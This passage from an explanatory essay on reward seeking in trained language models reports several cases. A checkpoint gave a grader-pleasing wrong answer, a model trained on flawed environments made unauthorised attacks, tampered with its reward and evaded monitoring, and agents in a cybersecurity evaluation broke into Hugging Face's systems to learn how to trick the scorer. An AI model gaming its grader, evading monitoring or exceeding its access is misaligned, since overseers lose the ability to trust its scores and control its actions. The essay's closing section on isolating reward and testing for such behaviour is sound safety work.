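These results come from one training run of an older model, and they don't quite test Turner's definition, because a model can use the kind of loop the grader rewards and still complete the task. Højmark and colleagues give one example that fits the definition better. When a user asked a late training checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

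Qi, Wright and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 of the company's production environments with known exploitable flaws. In simulated tests, the resulting model carried out unauthorised attacks, was willing to tamper with its own reward function and tried to evade monitoring. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The model they started from never carried out unauthorised attacks in these tests, so the training is a likely cause.

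In tests without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues also found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode. An agent that seeks reward only within the current episode has a reason to tamper with the reward it is about to receive, but not to influence the reward model that will train its successor. The experiment deliberately left out the company's usual safeguards against reward hacking, so it can't show how common the result is in normal training.

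An incident outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the investigation that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

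The agents also believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented this check. Their behaviour therefore followed their beliefs about the scoring rather than the scoring itself, as in the experiments with invented articles. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not do.

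Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, which isn't always reliable. Williams and colleagues found that training distorted their models' reasoning towards justifying whatever had earned reward, even though the researchers hadn't trained on any reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current agents explicitly reason about fooling graders. It also quotes Kunvar Thaman, who found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of the reward-hacking episodes in his benchmark and took this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that does this may be following a habit that training rewarded, without aiming at reward itself.

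Turner's argument still shows that a high reward in training doesn't prove that a policy aims for reward. But it no longer justifies assuming that trained language models won't aim for what a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both found models that did, at least within an episode.

### Keeping the reward process out of reach

Designers can calculate the reward for an episode with a copy of the reward model saved before the episode began, on a machine that the agent can't access. The agent then can't gain by changing the working copy, but it can still gain by giving the saved copy false inputs. Everitt and colleagues expect isolation to fail eventually against a sufficiently capable agent, so they would rather remove the incentive to tamper than rely on isolation alone.

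Human raters are harder to shield from the policy's influence, because they have to read what it writes. Designers can at least change when people rate it. A user who rates a booking assistant after receiving the ticket, or after the airline has found no booking, is much harder to fool than one who rates it at the end of the chat. But delayed ratings are scarcer and slower to collect, and they don't help if the conversation has changed what the user wants.

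Tests for reward-seeking should include situations where the model can tell that it is being graded and what would earn a high score, because the model that Qi and colleagues trained looked aligned when tested without such situations. Designers can run the same task twice and change only what the model believes about the grader. If the model's honesty also changes, a good score on an ordinary honesty test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is grading it.
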